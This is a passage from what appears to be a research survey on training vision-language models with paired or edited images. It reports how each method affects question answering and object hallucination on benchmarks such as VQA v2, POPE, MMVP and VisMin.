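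Training on the ordinary tasks alone lowered the score to 48.4%, so the pairs did not cause this loss. Before training, the model usually described both pictures and then chose, but afterwards it replied with a single word. Asking it to describe the pictures first recovered 10.7 points on average, so much of the drop comes from how the model answers.

### Varying the image in training

When a training pair asks the same question about two different pictures, a model can't use the wording to tell which answer goes with which picture. The test pairs in VQA v2 work the same way. However, the pictures can introduce other shortcuts.

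Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies*, point out that a second picture generated from a description often has a different style or background, so a model can learn to tell the two apart without using the relevant detail. They instead made the second picture by editing only that detail in the first. Every training method they tried did better with the edited pictures than with generated ones, but by only 0.08 to 1.23 points on average over five benchmarks. If models do learn from differences in style, this lowered their scores only slightly here.

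Sun, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer*, remove the influence of the wording from part of the training itself. A student model learns to imitate a teacher's probabilities for the original picture and for an edited one with a different answer. It also learns to imitate how the teacher's probabilities change between them. For each possible next word y and question q, that change is

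Δ(y) = log p(y | original, q) − log p(y | edited, q).

If the question alone raises the score for "four", it does so by the same amount with both pictures, so the subtraction leaves only the effect of the picture.

On 594 test pairs, this raised Qwen3.5-4B's Cross-World Pair Accuracy from 47.6% to 65.8%. Training on both pictures without the extra term gave 59.1%, no better than the 60.6% from a similar method that used only the original picture. The benefit of using paired pictures therefore came from training on the difference between them.

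Sun and colleagues also asked questions unrelated to the edit, much as BEAF asks about untouched objects. Pair accuracy on these rose from 59.9% to 73.6%, so the model had not just learned to change its answer whenever a picture changed. But the two pictures in a pair are not equally hard. Before training, the model got 79.5% of the edited pictures right and only 62.0% of the originals. An edit made to produce a particular answer may show that answer more clearly than an ordinary photograph does. Wrong labels on the originals would also produce this gap.

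The gains from training on minimal pairs can be narrow. *VisMin* (Awal, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2024) is an earlier collection of 64,392 generated training examples in which two pictures and their captions differ in one object, attribute, count or position. Training the open model Idefics2 on them raised its group score on VisMin's own test from 46.6% to 82.4%, but the score stayed at 22.5% on Winoground and rose by less than one point on MMVP.

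Qi and Wang trained Qwen3-VL on VisMin's data and found that it, too, improved mainly on the form of pair used in training. In VisMin's own format, its score on the two-image comparison rose from 74.3% to 92.1%. On the gold test it scored 86.9%, slightly below the untrained model.

Cui and colleagues, whose training improved Qwen3.5-9B's results on MMVP, edited each picture until one of the model's wrong answers became true. When they tested the parts of the method separately, training on the original pictures alone left pair accuracy on MMVP almost unchanged at 62.7%. Edits not aimed at the model's errors gave 69.3%, and edits aimed at those errors gave 74.0%, close to the full method's result. Unlike in Qi and Wang's experiment, choosing the model's own errors helped on a test that was not built from them.

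The pairs made less difference to free descriptions. The share with an invented object fell from 30.3% to 8.7% with the full method, but training on the original pictures alone lowered it to 11.0%. Shorter descriptions could explain some of that drop.

In September 2026, Xu and colleagues introduced "aligned" image pairs, each made up of a photograph and a copy with a faint pattern added, calculated to make the model give the opposite answer. The objects and the correct answer stay the same, so these are not contrast pairs in the sense used here. Training pulls the model's representation of the text towards the original photograph and away from the altered copy, although the text fits both equally well and only the pattern differs.

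This training raised accuracy on POPE's adversarial questions from 77.9% to 84.1% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 86.4% to 87.7% for Qwen2.5-VL, but only LLaVA became less likely to invent objects. The published precision and hit rates imply that LLaVA's false-alarm rate fell from about 35% to 22%, while Qwen's roughly doubled, from 5% to 10%. Qwen's accuracy rose only because it missed fewer objects that were present.

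When paired images share the same question, a question-only baseline always scores zero on pairs, so tests that vary the image need a counterpart to it. A classifier could try to tell edited pictures from originals without seeing the question, which would show whether traces of editing could give away the answer, as they might in BEAF. The other checks carry over directly. People should audit the labels of the pairs that models fail, and the test should include pairs that were not selected for difficulty and questions in more than one wording.
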